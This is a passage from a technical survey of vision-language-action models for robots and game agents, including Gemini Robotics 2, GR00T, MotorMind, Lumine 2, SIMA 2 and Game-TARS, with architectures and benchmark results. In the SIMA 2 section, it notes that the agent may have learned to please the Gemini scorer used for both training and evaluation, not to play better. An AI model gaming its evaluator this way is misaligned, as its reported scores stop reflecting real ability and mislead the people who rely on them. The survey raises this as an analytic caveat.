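$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} = 1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{vqa}},$$

where the first term covers FAST tokens and the second covers answers to questions about images. After 500,000 steps, they discarded the token output because of FAST's rounding errors and attached a new flow-matching head with random weights. The backbone continued to learn, at a lower rate than the head. This is the situation that knowledge insulation is meant to avoid, although the backbone had by then already learned about movement from tokens.

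On RoboTwin 2.0, the model succeeded in 93.6% of trials, compared with 79.8% for π0.5 in the same table. ABot-M0, whose head also predicts the clean action and trains on a similar loss, reached 85.6%, so the Meituan team attribute much of their result to the earlier training. They did not measure the FAST tokens' contribution separately. On RoboDojo, a harder set of 42 simulated two-armed tasks, a version with added memory had a success rate of only 15.7%. It sometimes responded to an unfamiliar instruction with a familiar action, such as grasping a box it should have aligned.

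The team also labelled good and bad behaviour without rating whole episodes. When the robot is about to fail, an operator moves it back to an earlier position and demonstrates the correct continuation. The model learns from both the robot's attempt, labelled as bad, and the operator's correction, labelled as good. Guidance like that in π0.7 then steers it towards the good behaviour. With this method, the robot plugged in an Ethernet cable in 70% of 30 trials.

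### JADE: a backbone that reads the noisy action

In π0 and its successors, the backbone processes the images and the instruction once, and the expert does all the denoising. In *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation*, Gong, Song and colleagues (2026) suspected that this wastes much of the backbone's ability to judge whether a movement suits the scene. Their model, JADE, starts from π0.5 and lets the backbone read the still-noisy movement at every denoising step.

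JADE uses the encoder of OAT, the tokeniser that orders its tokens from coarse to fine. The encoder compresses the noisy action chunk into eight vectors of four numbers each. JADE skips OAT's next step, which rounds these vectors to tokens, so the backbone receives continuous values. The backbone combines them with the images and the instruction, and the expert uses the result to compute its next step. JADE can still reuse the backbone's image computations and needs to rerun the backbone only for the eight vectors.

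The backbone also learns to predict the vectors of the clean movement from those of the noisy one, which gives it its own training signal, as FAST tokens do in π0.7. However, the flow loss also updates the backbone, so JADE has no knowledge insulation. This may be less risky than in π0 because JADE's expert was already trained as part of π0.5. The new connection between the networks also starts with a weight of zero, so at first the model behaves just like π0.5.

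Gong and colleagues trained JADE on RoboTwin 2.0's non-randomised scenes and tested it on the randomised ones, where it succeeded in 54.4% of trials, 8.4 percentage points more than π0.5. JADE's scores are not comparable with those of Meituan-Robotics-0 because Meituan used a different training set-up, in which π0.5 reached 76.8% on randomised scenes. On four real two-armed tasks, JADE's average success rate was 20.8 points higher than π0.5's.

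To check whether reading the action caused the improvement, the researchers replaced the eight action vectors with eight learned vectors that contained no information about the current movement. Success fell by up to 7.9 points. Running the backbone at every step takes extra time, but JADE can work with far fewer steps than the usual ten, which makes up for much of the delay.

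## Gemini Robotics 2: a reasoning model that directs an action model

π0.7 can take its sub-tasks, in words, from another model or from a person. Google DeepMind built a whole robot system around this division. One model plans and talks, a VLA moves the robot, and the two communicate in text. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes the three models of the July 2026 release:

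- Gemini Robotics ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning") is a vision-language model that takes text, images, video and audio as input. According to its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), it builds on the general-purpose model Gemini 3.5 Flash and outputs only text.
- Gemini Robotics 2 is the main VLA, which controls humanoids and other two-armed robots.
- Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is a smaller VLA that runs on the robot's own computer.

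### One request through both levels

ER 2 directs the robot through tool calls. A developer gives the model the name, purpose and parameters of each available function, and ER 2 requests one by writing a short structured text. A separate program carries out the request and returns the result. Hansen and Xu (2026) note in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the function can be a web search, a navigation program or any VLA.

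Suppose a user says "Pack the suitcase for a trip to London", an example from *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the technical report on an earlier version. With the interface in Google's *Robotics with streaming*, a guide for developers, ER 2 could handle the request like this:

1. ER 2 looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, and concludes that the suitcase needs a rain jacket.
2. It calls a function named `run_instruction` with the sentence "pack the rain jacket into the luggage".
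3. A program passes the sentence to the action model, which combines it with the camera images and produces motor commands.
4. Once a second, the program sends ER 2 the latest camera image and a prompt to check the scene. ER 2 calls `ack` if the step is going well, or `run_instruction` with the next sentence if the step is complete.
5. When everything is in the suitcase, ER 2 calls `reset` and informs the user.

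The repeated prompt in step 4, which Google calls a heartbeat, is necessary because video alone does not make the model respond. The guide also describes a simpler pattern for actions with a clear end, such as driving to a named place. In this pattern, ER 2 waits for the program to return a status such as "success", then chooses the next action.

The action model therefore receives a sentence, and ER 2 receives a status or one image per second. A glass falls from a 75 cm table in about 0.4 seconds, so the whole fall can happen between two images.

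ER 2 also makes mistakes about what the images show. When Hansen and Xu's team asked it to sort video frames into five levels of progress, from 0–20% to 80–100% complete, it was right 57.4% of the time. It did better at finding the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. That error could cause a robot to overfill a cup, though it would matter little when handling a jacket.

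### Written reasoning in Gemini Robotics 1.5

The first Gemini Robotics model, from early 2025, needed separately trained versions for a two-armed Franka robot and the Apollo humanoid. Version 1.5, from later that year, controlled both robots and ALOHA with the same weights. The 1.5 report attributes this to a new architecture and a training method called Motion Transfer, but does not explain how either works.

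The action model in version 1.5 could also write text between movements. It divided "pack the rain jacket into the luggage" into steps lasting a few seconds each, such as "pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe", and could then describe single motions, such as "move the gripper to the left". It added this text to its own input before producing the actions. The developers argue that this splits one hard problem into two easier ones. The model first uses its backbone's knowledge of images and language to turn the task into short commands, then turns those into motor commands, which is a simpler mapping to learn.

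Writing text before acting improved progress on tasks with several steps, such as sorting clothes by colour. In one run, a water bottle slipped from Apollo's right hand and landed near its left. The model then wrote an instruction to pick up the bottle with the left hand. The developers also expect the text to help people predict the robot's next step, though their evidence is a few example runs.

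On eight longer tasks, the action model alone completed at most 44% of a task on average, even with written reasoning. With ER 1.5 as the planner, the average was often close to 80%. The developers also used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model, to plan for the same action model.

| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | ER 1.5 as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
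| Step ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Action model did not complete the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

A better planner, ER 1.5, halved the failures without any change to the action model. But more than half of the remaining failures came from planning or from misjudging when a step was complete. The action model's own failures also fell, perhaps because ER 1.5 gave it easier instructions to follow.

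### What Google DeepMind has published about the action models

Parada reports that Gemini Robotics 2 can control the two-fingered grippers of the Franka Duo and the whole body of Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid, including a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom. When told to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf, Apollo 2 walked to a table, picked up the can, took a few steps to the shelves and put it in the bin. Parada gives no success rates and acknowledges that the robots still need to move faster.

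*Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card for the smaller VLA, lists text, images and the robot's own sensor readings, such as joint positions, as inputs and "robot actions as numerical values" as outputs. According to the card, the model uses technology from Gemini Robotics 1.5 and Google's small Gemma models, but the card does not give the number of parameters or the control frequency. Binned tokens, written digits and an action head all ultimately produce numerical values, so outsiders can't tell which of these action formats Google uses. The Gemini results are therefore not evidence for or against any of them.

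Google DeepMind tested how quickly On-Device 2 learns to control a robot that appears only in the last stage of training. The table shows success rates with the least and the most training data per task.

| Robot | On-Device 1 | On-Device 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SO101 | 0.0% → 6.7% | 6.7% → 53.3% |
| Dexmate | 13.3% → 33.3% | 24.4% → 75.6% |

On-Device 2 gained much more from the additional data on both robots. According to Parada, adapting it to a new two-armed robot typically takes fewer than 200 examples. The card does not give the number of trials. All the SO101 rates are multiples of one fifteenth, so they may come from as few as 15 trials each. Even then, a rise from 6.7% to 53.3% would be hard to explain by chance. The comparison does not show which changes between the two versions caused the larger gains.

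According to the card, On-Device 2 generalises poorly to tasks unlike those in its training data and has difficulty controlling robots with many joints. Google DeepMind evaluated it mainly on standing two-armed robots and recommends adding a reasoning model and conventional safety controls.

### GR00T: vectors instead of sentences

NVIDIA's GR00T models also have a slow part and a fast part, but the slow part passes vectors to the fast part instead of words. In *GR00T N1* (2025), a vision-language model with 1.34 billion parameters processes the images and the instruction at 10 Hz. A flow-matching module reads the vectors from that model's twelfth layer and produces commands at 120 Hz, computing 16 at a time in four denoising steps. Each type of robot has its own set of small networks, which convert its joint readings and commands to and from a common format.

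NVIDIA trained the two parts together, so the error in the predicted movement could change the image encoder to supply what the action module needed. The backbone's language part stayed frozen, so less of the backbone was trained in GR00T N1 than in π0, but more than in the fully frozen version that Driess and colleagues tested.

For a later version, *GR00T N1.6* (2025), NVIDIA also trained the top four layers of the backbone during pretraining, but still found it difficult to make one model follow instructions across many tasks. GR00T N1.7 (NVIDIA, 2026), released in April, kept the two-part design with a newer backbone.

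The vectors can carry details that a short instruction omits, such as the exact angle of a handle. But people can't read them, and a developer who switches backbones has to retrain the action module to use the new backbone's vectors.

GR00T 2, announced in November 2026, is a world action model, so it predicts images as well as actions. The journalist 易 (2026) reports in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* that a separate reasoning model can plan for GR00T 2 and check its work, much as ER 2 does for Google's action models. With this arrangement, a robot succeeded in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts at assembling each of three kinds of toy.

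### MotorMind: a general model without a trained action model

*MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) removes the trained action model and uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a general vision-language model, without training it on any robot data. The model proposes short lists of moves, such as opening the gripper, moving left a given number of millimetres and descending. A fixed program checks the moves, converts them into motion for the particular robot, and reports how far the arm actually moved and whether the gripper holds anything.

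The same model has several roles, each with its own prompt. The planner divides the task into sub-goals and states how to recognise when each is complete. The executor proposes the moves. The monitor watches new images while the arm moves and can cancel queued moves. The verifier then checks the outcome. The model also keeps a short record of what has happened so far.

Removing the planner role reduced success to zero. Removing the ability to revise the plan reduced it from 66.7% to 36.7%. Removing the verifier lowered it by only 6.7 points, a difference of a few trials.

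In 120 trials on a physical xArm6 robot, MotorMind placed a cube, a piece of corn or a battery in a bowl or box 95% of the time. In half of these trials, a person moved or replaced the object after the robot had started.

Qwen was weakest at choosing the right movement. In a test with still images, it picked the correct type of next move in 36% of 80 questions and got none of the 19 rotations right. GPT-6 Astra picked the correct type in 60% but took 8.7 seconds per question, compared with 0.3 seconds for Qwen.

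### Does a separate planner help?

Li and colleagues also tested a π0.5 model fine-tuned on LIBERO, both alone and under two other planning systems, VoLoAgent and Harness VLA. Both planners used the same Qwen model as MotorMind. The tests used LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that changes the wording, objects, positions or goals of LIBERO tasks. Each score is based on about 60 trials.

| Success rate | Original tasks | New wording | New objects | New positions | New goals |
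|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 98.3% | 98.3% | 95.0% | 36.7% | 23.3% |
| π0.5 with VoLoAgent | 81.7% | 88.3% | 83.3% | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| π0.5 with Harness VLA, no practice | 31.7% | 30.0% | 31.7% | 28.3% | 25.0% |
| π0.5 with Harness VLA, ten practice attempts per task | 80.0% | 75.0% | 66.7% | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| MotorMind | 66.7% | 58.3% | 46.7% | 51.7% | 58.3% |

Both planners made π0.5 worse on the original tasks, probably because π0.5 had learned complete LIBERO instructions, while a planner sends it its own instructions. Planning helped mainly when the goal changed, and then only for Harness VLA after practice, which let it record which instructions worked. In a second configuration with ten attempts, Harness VLA reached 45% on new goals. A planner also can't supply motor skills that the action model lacks. VoLoAgent failed every trial when it used a π0.5 that had not been trained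 on LIBERO.

MotorMind, which used no LIBERO demonstrations, did much better than π0.5 when the goal changed. However, it took an average of 223 seconds per attempt on the original tasks, compared with 6 seconds for π0.5. Many tasks people want robots to do, such as catching a sliding object, don't allow delays that long.

Written instructions make the parts easier to replace. Hansen and Xu's team connected ER 2 to Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, through the robot's existing software, and to a human operator who carried out the instructions by remote control. When Li and colleagues replaced Qwen with GPT-6 Sol, MotorMind's success on the original tasks rose from 66.7% to 83.3%, although they ran each task only once for this comparison. A person can also read the instructions and see, for example, that the planner chose the wrong jacket. It is harder to tell whether a single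 network misunderstood the request or moved poorly.

But a sentence leaves out much of what the planner has inferred from the images. "Pack the rain jacket into the luggage" does not specify where to grip the jacket or which items it must not crush. The action model has to infer these details again with a smaller backbone. π0.7's subgoal images and GR00T's vectors are two ways to pass them on.

Some errors can also go undetected at both levels. If ER 2 names the wrong jacket, the action model may pack it perfectly and the program will return "success". ER 2 can check the next image, but may repeat the mistake that led to the instruction. MotorMind has the same weakness, because one model both chooses the moves and judges the result. Its most common errors were choosing the wrong object or location, and it often declared a step complete too early.

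## Lumine 2: playing full-length games by generating key presses and mouse movements

Gemini Robotics 2 uses separate models for planning and movement, whereas Lumine, a game agent from ByteDance's Seed research team (*Lumine*, 2025), uses one vision-language model for both. The model generates its thoughts and key presses as text in the same sequence. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) describes a successor that can finish the main story of a large commercial game, which takes about a day of continuous play. Like SIMA 2, Game-TARS and NitroGen, both agents work from the screen image, without access to the game's internal state.

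### Why keys suit a language model

A key is either down or up, so a key press can be represented exactly, without binning. Many online guides tell players to hold W to walk forward or press F to open a chest, and a model pretrained on such text probably has some idea of what "W" does before it trains on any gameplay. Lumine's developers argue that robot commands carry much less meaning, and that game agents with new action tokens or a separate action head fail to use what the model learned from such text. Hancock and colleagues' robot trials give this argument some support, since familiar digits worked better than rare tokens on unfamiliar tasks. However, the same key can open a door in one game and throw a grenade in another, so the agent still has to work out from the screen what a key does.

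Another advantage of games is that almost every computer player uses the same kind of keyboard and mouse. Recordings from different people and different games therefore share one action format, while recordings from two robots often don't.

Mouse movement, which turns the camera in most 3D games, raises the same difficulty as a joint angle. Lumine writes horizontal and vertical movement as whole numbers between −1000 and 1000, in ordinary digits, much as VLA-0 writes commands for a robot arm. The numbers describe how far the mouse moves from its current position. Many agents for office software instead give a point on the screen for the cursor to jump to before clicking, which works for a web page but can't turn a camera.

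### Decoding one of Lumine's actions

Lumine receives a frame of 1280 × 720 pixels every 200 milliseconds, or five times a second. For each frame it writes one line of text, such as this example from the developers:

`92 0 0; Shift W; Shift W; Shift W; F W; F W; F`

The three numbers before the first semicolon mean that the mouse moves 92 units to the right, does not move vertically and does not scroll. A program spreads the movement evenly over the 200 milliseconds. The other six parts list the keys that are down in six consecutive 33-millisecond intervals.

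| Time | Keys down | Effect in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0–100 ms | Shift and W | The character dashes towards a treasure chest |
| 100–167 ms | F and W | The dash ends, and the character reaches the chest and tries to open it |
| 167–200 ms | F | The character stops walking |

A key that appears in consecutive intervals stays down, so F here is one press of 100 milliseconds. To tap F twice, the model would leave it out of an interval between the two presses. Each interval can contain up to four keys, including mouse buttons, which is enough for the key combinations of a fast fight. Keys can change 30 times a second, but the mouse's direction can change only five times a second.

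The line is an action chunk in the sense used for robots, and it is short because every key name takes a single token. A typical line has about 20 tokens, so one second of play takes about 100. The line lists actions in time order, so a program can carry out the first interval as soon as the model writes the semicolon that ends it. Lumine's text format makes this possible without the specially designed tokeniser that NAT needed.

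When the model doesn't generate a thought first, the actions for the first interval are ready about 114 milliseconds after the screenshot. Those for each later interval take 3 milliseconds on average and 12 at most, well under the interval's length of 33 milliseconds. The developers made the system 25 times faster by using 8-bit weights, speculative decoding in which a program guesses the spaces and semicolons, and several other changes. It still needed a server with four data-centre GPUs, and the agent acts on images roughly 200 milliseconds old, which can matter when it has to dodge.

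### How often Lumine thinks before acting

The first token of every step is either a marker that opens a thought or a marker that opens an action. If the model opens a thought, it writes a sentence or two about what has happened and what to do next, closes the thought, and then writes the action. With $o$ for frames, $r$ for thoughts and $a$ for actions, the model's distribution at step $t$ is

$$\pi(a_t, r_t \mid o_{\le t}, r_{<t}, a_{<t}) = \pi(r_t \mid o_{\le t}, r_{<t}, a_{<t})\;\pi(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, r_{\le t}, a_{<t}),$$

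where $r_t$ is empty in steps without a thought. π0.5 also writes a sub-task before it moves, but it passes the movement to an action expert. In Lumine, one output produces the decision to think, the thought and the key presses.

To train Lumine to reason, the developers had people write thoughts only at decision points, such as when an enemy appears or a task is complete. In this data, a new thought comes every 3.2 seconds on average, or about one step in 16. The thoughts average 37 tokens, and writing one raises the delay before the first key press to about 234 milliseconds. The character stands idle for a moment, but thoughts are rare enough that the developers noticed no effect on the smoothness of play.

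Thinking at every step would be much slower. When the developers tested general models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same tasks, they had to pause the game because a response could take 30 seconds.

### Three stages of training

Lumine starts from Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. Lumine's developers paid people to play Genshin Impact, an open-world role-playing game, from a new account through all of the game's first region, Mondstadt. This produced 2,424 hours of video with matching key presses and mouse movements.

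| Stage | Data | What the model learns | Training time on H100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,731 hours of play without labels | To act sensibly in the situation on the screen | 19,008 GPU-hours |
| Instruction following | 200 hours with written instructions | To do what a sentence asks | 1,664 GPU-hours |
| Reasoning | 15 hours with written thoughts | To set its own next goal | 64 GPU-hours |

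Before pretraining, the developers removed 95% of the idle moments. They kept aimless wandering and mistakes, which they think make the model more robust. About a fifth of the mixture was ordinary web data with images and text, included to preserve the backbone's general knowledge.

After pretraining, the model would pick up a nearby flower or attack a nearby enemy, but it had trouble stopping what it was doing to go somewhere else. The developers therefore looked for moments when a player switched activity. People labelled 165 hours of play with 38 kinds of activity, and a small model trained on these labels then labelled the rest. GPT-4.1 wrote instructions for four-second clips around each switch and discarded clips whose labels looked wrong.

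The written thoughts came from 27 recordings of the first act of the story. The developers kept the idle moments in these recordings so that the model would learn when to wait.

The developers compared pretraining for 7-billion-parameter and 2-billion-parameter versions of the model that received only the current frame. Both improved with up to about 1,200 hours of data. Beyond that, the larger model continued to improve in both loss and success rate in the game, while the smaller model's loss kept falling but its success rate got worse. A lower loss on recorded actions is therefore not a reliable sign of better play, just as lower reconstruction error did not always mean a better robot policy.

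### What Lumine could do

Lumine succeeded in more than 80% of short tasks lasting from ten seconds to several minutes, such as collecting an item or talking to a named character. It also completed the first act of the Mondstadt story, about an hour of play, as efficiently as expert players. It did comparably well on the second and third acts, which take people about four hours. Those acts were in the pretraining data but were not covered by the written thoughts.

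It also completed the first one-hour mission in Liyue, a region it had never trained on. Without further training, it played through the opening chapter of Honkai: Star Rail, which takes about five hours, and finished a 100-minute mission in Wuthering Waves. These two games were not a random choice, since Wuthering Waves has exploration and combat much like Genshin Impact's, and Honkai: Star Rail comes from the same studio as Genshin Impact.

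### Lumine 2's two memories

Lumine's memory was limited to its latest thought and at most 20 frames, or four seconds, of gameplay. Each new thought cleared the frames, so earlier information remained only if that thought included it.

Lumine 2 keeps the last 24 seconds and an episodic history that covers several minutes. The episodic history consists of the model's earlier thoughts, according to *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

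At five frames a second, 24 seconds is 120 frames. Each frame took up about 1,200 positions in Lumine's input, so 120 frames of that size would fill about 144,000. No single graphics card could reprocess all of them every 200 milliseconds, so the program has to store the attention keys and values that the backbone computed for earlier frames and add only those for the newest one.

Once the memory is full, deleting the oldest frame leaves the stored keys and values of the later frames slightly out of date, because the backbone computed them with the deleted frame in its input. Lumine used a sliding window, which drops the oldest frame whenever a new one arrives and reuses the stored keys and values of the rest. Its developers found that this harmed performance on long tasks, but that clearing the frames at each new thought largely fixed the problem.

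Another option is to let the memory grow to a limit, then cut it back all at once and recompute what remains, so that its length over time follows a sawtooth pattern. A window that grows from 60 to 120 frames and then returns to the latest 60 needs this recomputation only once every 12 seconds. Zou calls Lumine 2's method Sliding-And-Sawtooth Hybrid (SASH), which suggests that it combines the two approaches, perhaps with a sliding window for recent frames and a sawtooth for the older record.

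SASH and a purpose-built program for running the model let Lumine 2 play in real time on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, while the card also runs the game. Faisal reports that the backbone is Qwen3.5-9B and that the agent uses 14.1 GB of memory. Nine billion weights at 16 bits each would alone take 18 GB, so the program presumably stores them in a more compact form.

The action format seems to have changed little. Faisal reports that Lumine 2, like Lumine, takes 720p frames five times a second and acts in steps of 200 milliseconds. The developers therefore probably kept the format of writing actions as a line of text, though details such as the six key intervals may have changed.

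The training data changed much more, growing from 1,731 hours of one game to over 10,000 hours across 134 games, an average of about 75 hours per game. Faisal adds that the developers released 8,788 hours of this data and the model's weights.

### Full-length games and the conditions of the test

Lumine 2 needed 23.7 hours to finish the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 and roughly 23 to finish that of Marvel's Spider-Man 2. Zou describes it as the first agent to complete the main stories of modern games this large. Faisal compares the Cyberpunk time with an average of 27.3 hours for human players. People who stop to explore or listen to the dialogue raise that average, so the comparison does not show that the agent fights or drives better than human players.

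Lumine 2 completed the Mondstadt storyline in Genshin Impact in 14.3 hours, starting from a new account. People need five hours for the same missions. Much of the difference is probably time spent on other activities to raise the account's rank, because the game unlocks later acts only after a player reaches a certain rank.

The agent also completed the story of Phantom Liberty, an expansion of Cyberpunk 2077 that was absent from its training data. The expansion has new missions and a new district, so this is good evidence that the agent did not need to memorise a route through the story. But the expansion shares its controls and most of its combat with the main game, so only new games can show how the agent handles unfamiliar controls. In one such game, Phantom Blade Zero, Zou reports hours of meaningful progress but not a completed story.

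The same goes for most of the other games. Lumine 2 made hours of progress in more than 30 of them, including The Witcher 3, Diablo IV and Black Myth: Wukong. Faisal reports that it raised a World of Warcraft character to level 31 in 21 hours. Kaneko (2026) writes in *『サイバーパンク2077』を“24時間以内”にクリアする汎用ゲームAIが現れる。でも性能は作品によりけり、結構ドジな一面も* that its performance varies by game and that it sometimes plays clumsily.

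According to Faisal, the developers published no retry counts or success rates for individual games, so the 23.7-hour run could be the only one or the best of several. Completion times also don't show failures within a run, because games of this kind usually return a dead character to a recent save point and let the player try again.

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes another long run in which agents completed a game despite failing often. Four agents defeated Minecraft's final dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, without human intervention. They died 605 times in total, and each agent died about once every 11 minutes on average. Rather than pressing keys, the agents wrote 2,783 programs that controlled their characters through a software library.

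### Is memory now the main limit?

Zou concludes that low-level control is no longer Lumine 2's main bottleneck. Its recurring failures suggest problems with memory and in-context learning, which is learning something new from the input without changing the weights. A person who reads once that an enemy is vulnerable to fire can use this for the rest of the game, but Lumine 2 can use it only while the message is still in one of its two histories, or if the weakness was already in its training data.

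The conclusion is plausible because those histories are short. Twenty-four seconds is 0.03% of a 23.7-hour game, and even ten minutes would be 0.7%. An agent that searched a building an hour ago has no record of the search and may repeat it.

Lumine can probably finish a story that lasts a day largely because games keep track of things for the player. They mark the next destination on the map, list unfinished missions and save progress automatically. Lumine's developers tested whether their model could follow such markers, and they chose Genshin Impact partly because it explains each new feature on the screen and keeps the explanations in an archive. With this help, an agent can get through a long story by repeatedly going to the next marker and dealing with whatever it finds there. Completing the story is therefore weaker evidence of long-term planning than the number of hours suggests.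 This explanation also fits Zou's conclusion, since an agent with a short memory should get stuck mainly where the game gives no reminder.

The conclusion about control concerns only which failures were most common, and the agent learned this level of control from thousands of hours of recorded play. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) similarly describes the first Lumine as well suited to testing games with fast combat but dependent on a specially trained control model. Control could become the bottleneck again in games that require more precise timing than those Lumine 2 completed.

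A longer window would reduce forgetting, but each additional second adds five frames for the model to store and process. *ASH* (2026) describes a more selective memory. When a classifier labels the current moment as key, the program stores what was on the screen. The policy then receives its most recent steps and the latest key moments. A stored image can preserve a detail, such as the symbol on a door, that a 37-token thought would leave out. The method still depends on the classifier recognising, when the symbol appears, that it will matter later.

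### What could carry over to robots

Robots probably need memory too. A robot looking for scissors in a kitchen has to remember which drawers it has already opened. Robots may need a good memory more than game agents do, because their surroundings contain fewer reminders like a game's mission list. π0.7's earlier camera images cover only a few seconds, even less than Lumine 2's recent history.

Lumine's training recipe might also work for robots, since only a small part of the data needed written instructions. The rest would be harder to collect for robots than for games, because somebody has to operate a robot for every hour of data, while a program can log key presses on any player's computer.

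The finding that control is no longer the bottleneck does not carry over to robots. When a player presses F, the game moves the character's hand to the lid from wherever it was and opens the chest. When the player holds W on a slope, the game keeps the character upright. The game handles most of the movement that a robot policy has to produce through joint commands, so "low-level control" in a game is closer to choosing among ready-made skills. On real arms, small movement errors still decide whether a task succeeds, as when NAT's policy closed the gripper just above the grapes.

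Failed attempts also matter much less in a game. An agent that eventually wins a fight gets the same credit as one that wins at once, and its earlier deaths do no lasting damage. A robot can't undo dropping a glass, so an error rate that hardly slows a game agent down could make a household robot unusable.

According to Faisal, the developers warn that Lumine 2 sends its key presses and clicks to the whole operating system. If another window comes to the front, the agent's next clicks land there, so its mistakes can do harm outside the game.

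## SIMA 2, Game-TARS and NitroGen: game agents with and without a language model

Lumine's developers write key presses as text so that the agent can use what its backbone learned about games from text. Other developers differ on how much a game agent needs such a backbone. In *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's SIMA Team fine-tuned a Gemini model to play, reason and talk. ByteDance's *Game-TARS* (2025) describes a vision-language model trained on hundreds of games. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) left out the language model, so their agent reacts only to the picture on the screen.

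| | SIMA 2 | Game-TARS | NitroGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Gemini Flash-Lite | Vision-language models from ByteDance and Alibaba | SigLIP 2 image encoder |
| Output | Keys, mouse movements, reasoning and dialogue | Keys, mouse movements and reasoning | Gamepad commands |
| Training games | 10, including research environments | About 500 | More than 1,000 |
| Takes written instructions | Yes | Yes | No |

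### SIMA 2 compared with SIMA 1 and with people

SIMA 2 takes 720p frames and an instruction as input and outputs structured text, which a program converts into mouse movements, clicks and presses of any of 96 keys. The same text can contain reasoning or a message to the user. When a user told it to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it interpreted this as the red house and walked there.

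Most of the training data for SIMA 2 came from people playing games. For part of it, one person gave live instructions while another played, so each instruction came before the actions it caused. The recordings contained no reasoning or dialogue, so Gemini Pro wrote some for a small number of good examples. The agent then practised by trial and error on tasks with a clear test of success.

SIMA 1, the 2024 predecessor of SIMA 2, learned language only from the labels on its gameplay recordings and could not write anything. SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA 1's average success rate in the training games and came close to the rate of people who had played those games before. It remained weaker than people in combat and in gathering resources. The improvement over SIMA 1 can't be attributed to Gemini alone, because the SIMA Team also changed the training data and added practice by trial and error.

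The team also tested both agents in two games they had not been trained on, Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA. SIMA 2's success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in each. In Minecraft, SIMA 1 completed 2 of 50 types of task and SIMA 2 completed 26. People who were new to these games succeeded in about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks. *SIMA 2* warns against comparing these figures directly with the agent's, because people mostly ran out of time while the agent explored poorly.

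SIMA 2 could also follow instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although the gameplay instructions it was trained on were all in English. This ability must come from Gemini, so it is better evidence for the value of a language backbone than the overall success rate is.

### What the gameplay training cost Gemini

Compared with the same Gemini model without gameplay training, SIMA 2 scored 8.4% lower on coding, 15.4% lower on competition mathematics and 19.5% lower on a hard science test. These are relative losses, so a science score of 60 would fall to about 48. The SIMA Team call the losses minor, though the science loss seems too large for that. Still, SIMA 2 kept far more of its general ability than OpenVLA, whose accuracy fell to zero on several question-answering tests. The team found it crucial to mix the gameplay with the kind of data Gemini was originally trained on.

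Without gameplay training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of the tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. Gameplay training therefore reduced general ability but greatly improved play.

### Learning a new game from its own attempts

SIMA 2 can also improve without further human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposes a task that suits the current scene, SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100. The developers then train SIMA 2 on its scored attempts and repeat the process.

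They tested this in ASKA on a fixed set of tasks, counting a score of 50 as success. SIMA 2 succeeded on less than a quarter of the tasks at first and on all of them after several rounds, when its average score was also higher than that of experienced players. However, the same Gemini scorer was used for both training and the final evaluation, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned what Gemini scores highly rather than how to play better. A second test depended less on the scorer. After training on tasks proposed by Gemini, the agent followed a person's instructions and built a shelter within an hour of play, getting much further through the game than the original SIMA 2.

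The team repeated the experiment in Genie 3, a model that generates worlds an agent can explore. Practice in city scenes also raised SIMA 2's scores on most tasks in natural landscapes. The method depends on language because one model has to put the tasks into words and the agent has to understand them.

### Game-TARS: three primitives and a loss that discounts repetition

Game-TARS builds its actions from three primitives: `mouseMove(dx, dy)` moves the mouse relative to its current position, `mouseClick(button)` clicks, and `keyPress(keys)` presses one or more keys. Its developers trained it on about 20,000 hours of play and more than 500 billion tokens, about 200 billion of them from ordinary image, video and text data. People said their thoughts aloud during part of the gameplay, and the model learned from the transcripts to reason only at important moments.

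Over 90% of the actions in these recordings repeat the previous one, because players hold keys down. A model can therefore reach a low loss by copying, as with binned robot commands at high frequencies. Where Lumine's developers removed idle moments, *Game-TARS* keeps every step and reduces the weight of repetitions:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \gamma^{\,k_t-1} \log p(a_t \mid H_t), \qquad \gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

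Here $a_t$ is the action, $H_t$ is the history up to that point, and $k_t$ is the number of consecutive steps with the same action, including the current one. If a player holds W for ten steps, the weights are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, which add up to about 2. The first step, when the player presses W, therefore gets about half the total weight instead of a tenth.

With this weighting, the model's accuracy at predicting recorded actions fell from 59% to 47% overall but rose from 12% to 39% on non-repeated actions. Success in Minecraft combat rose from 14.5% to 22.2%, with smaller gains on other tasks. This is another case in which higher accuracy on recorded actions went with worse play.

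The developers also had to stop the model from defaulting to familiar keys. During fine-tuning, they sometimes replaced W with another key, such as X, and stated in the prompt that X now meant "move forward". The model then had to use the controls given in the prompt instead of the usual ones. An agent without language input would have to discover a new key layout by trial and error.

### Game-TARS against general models

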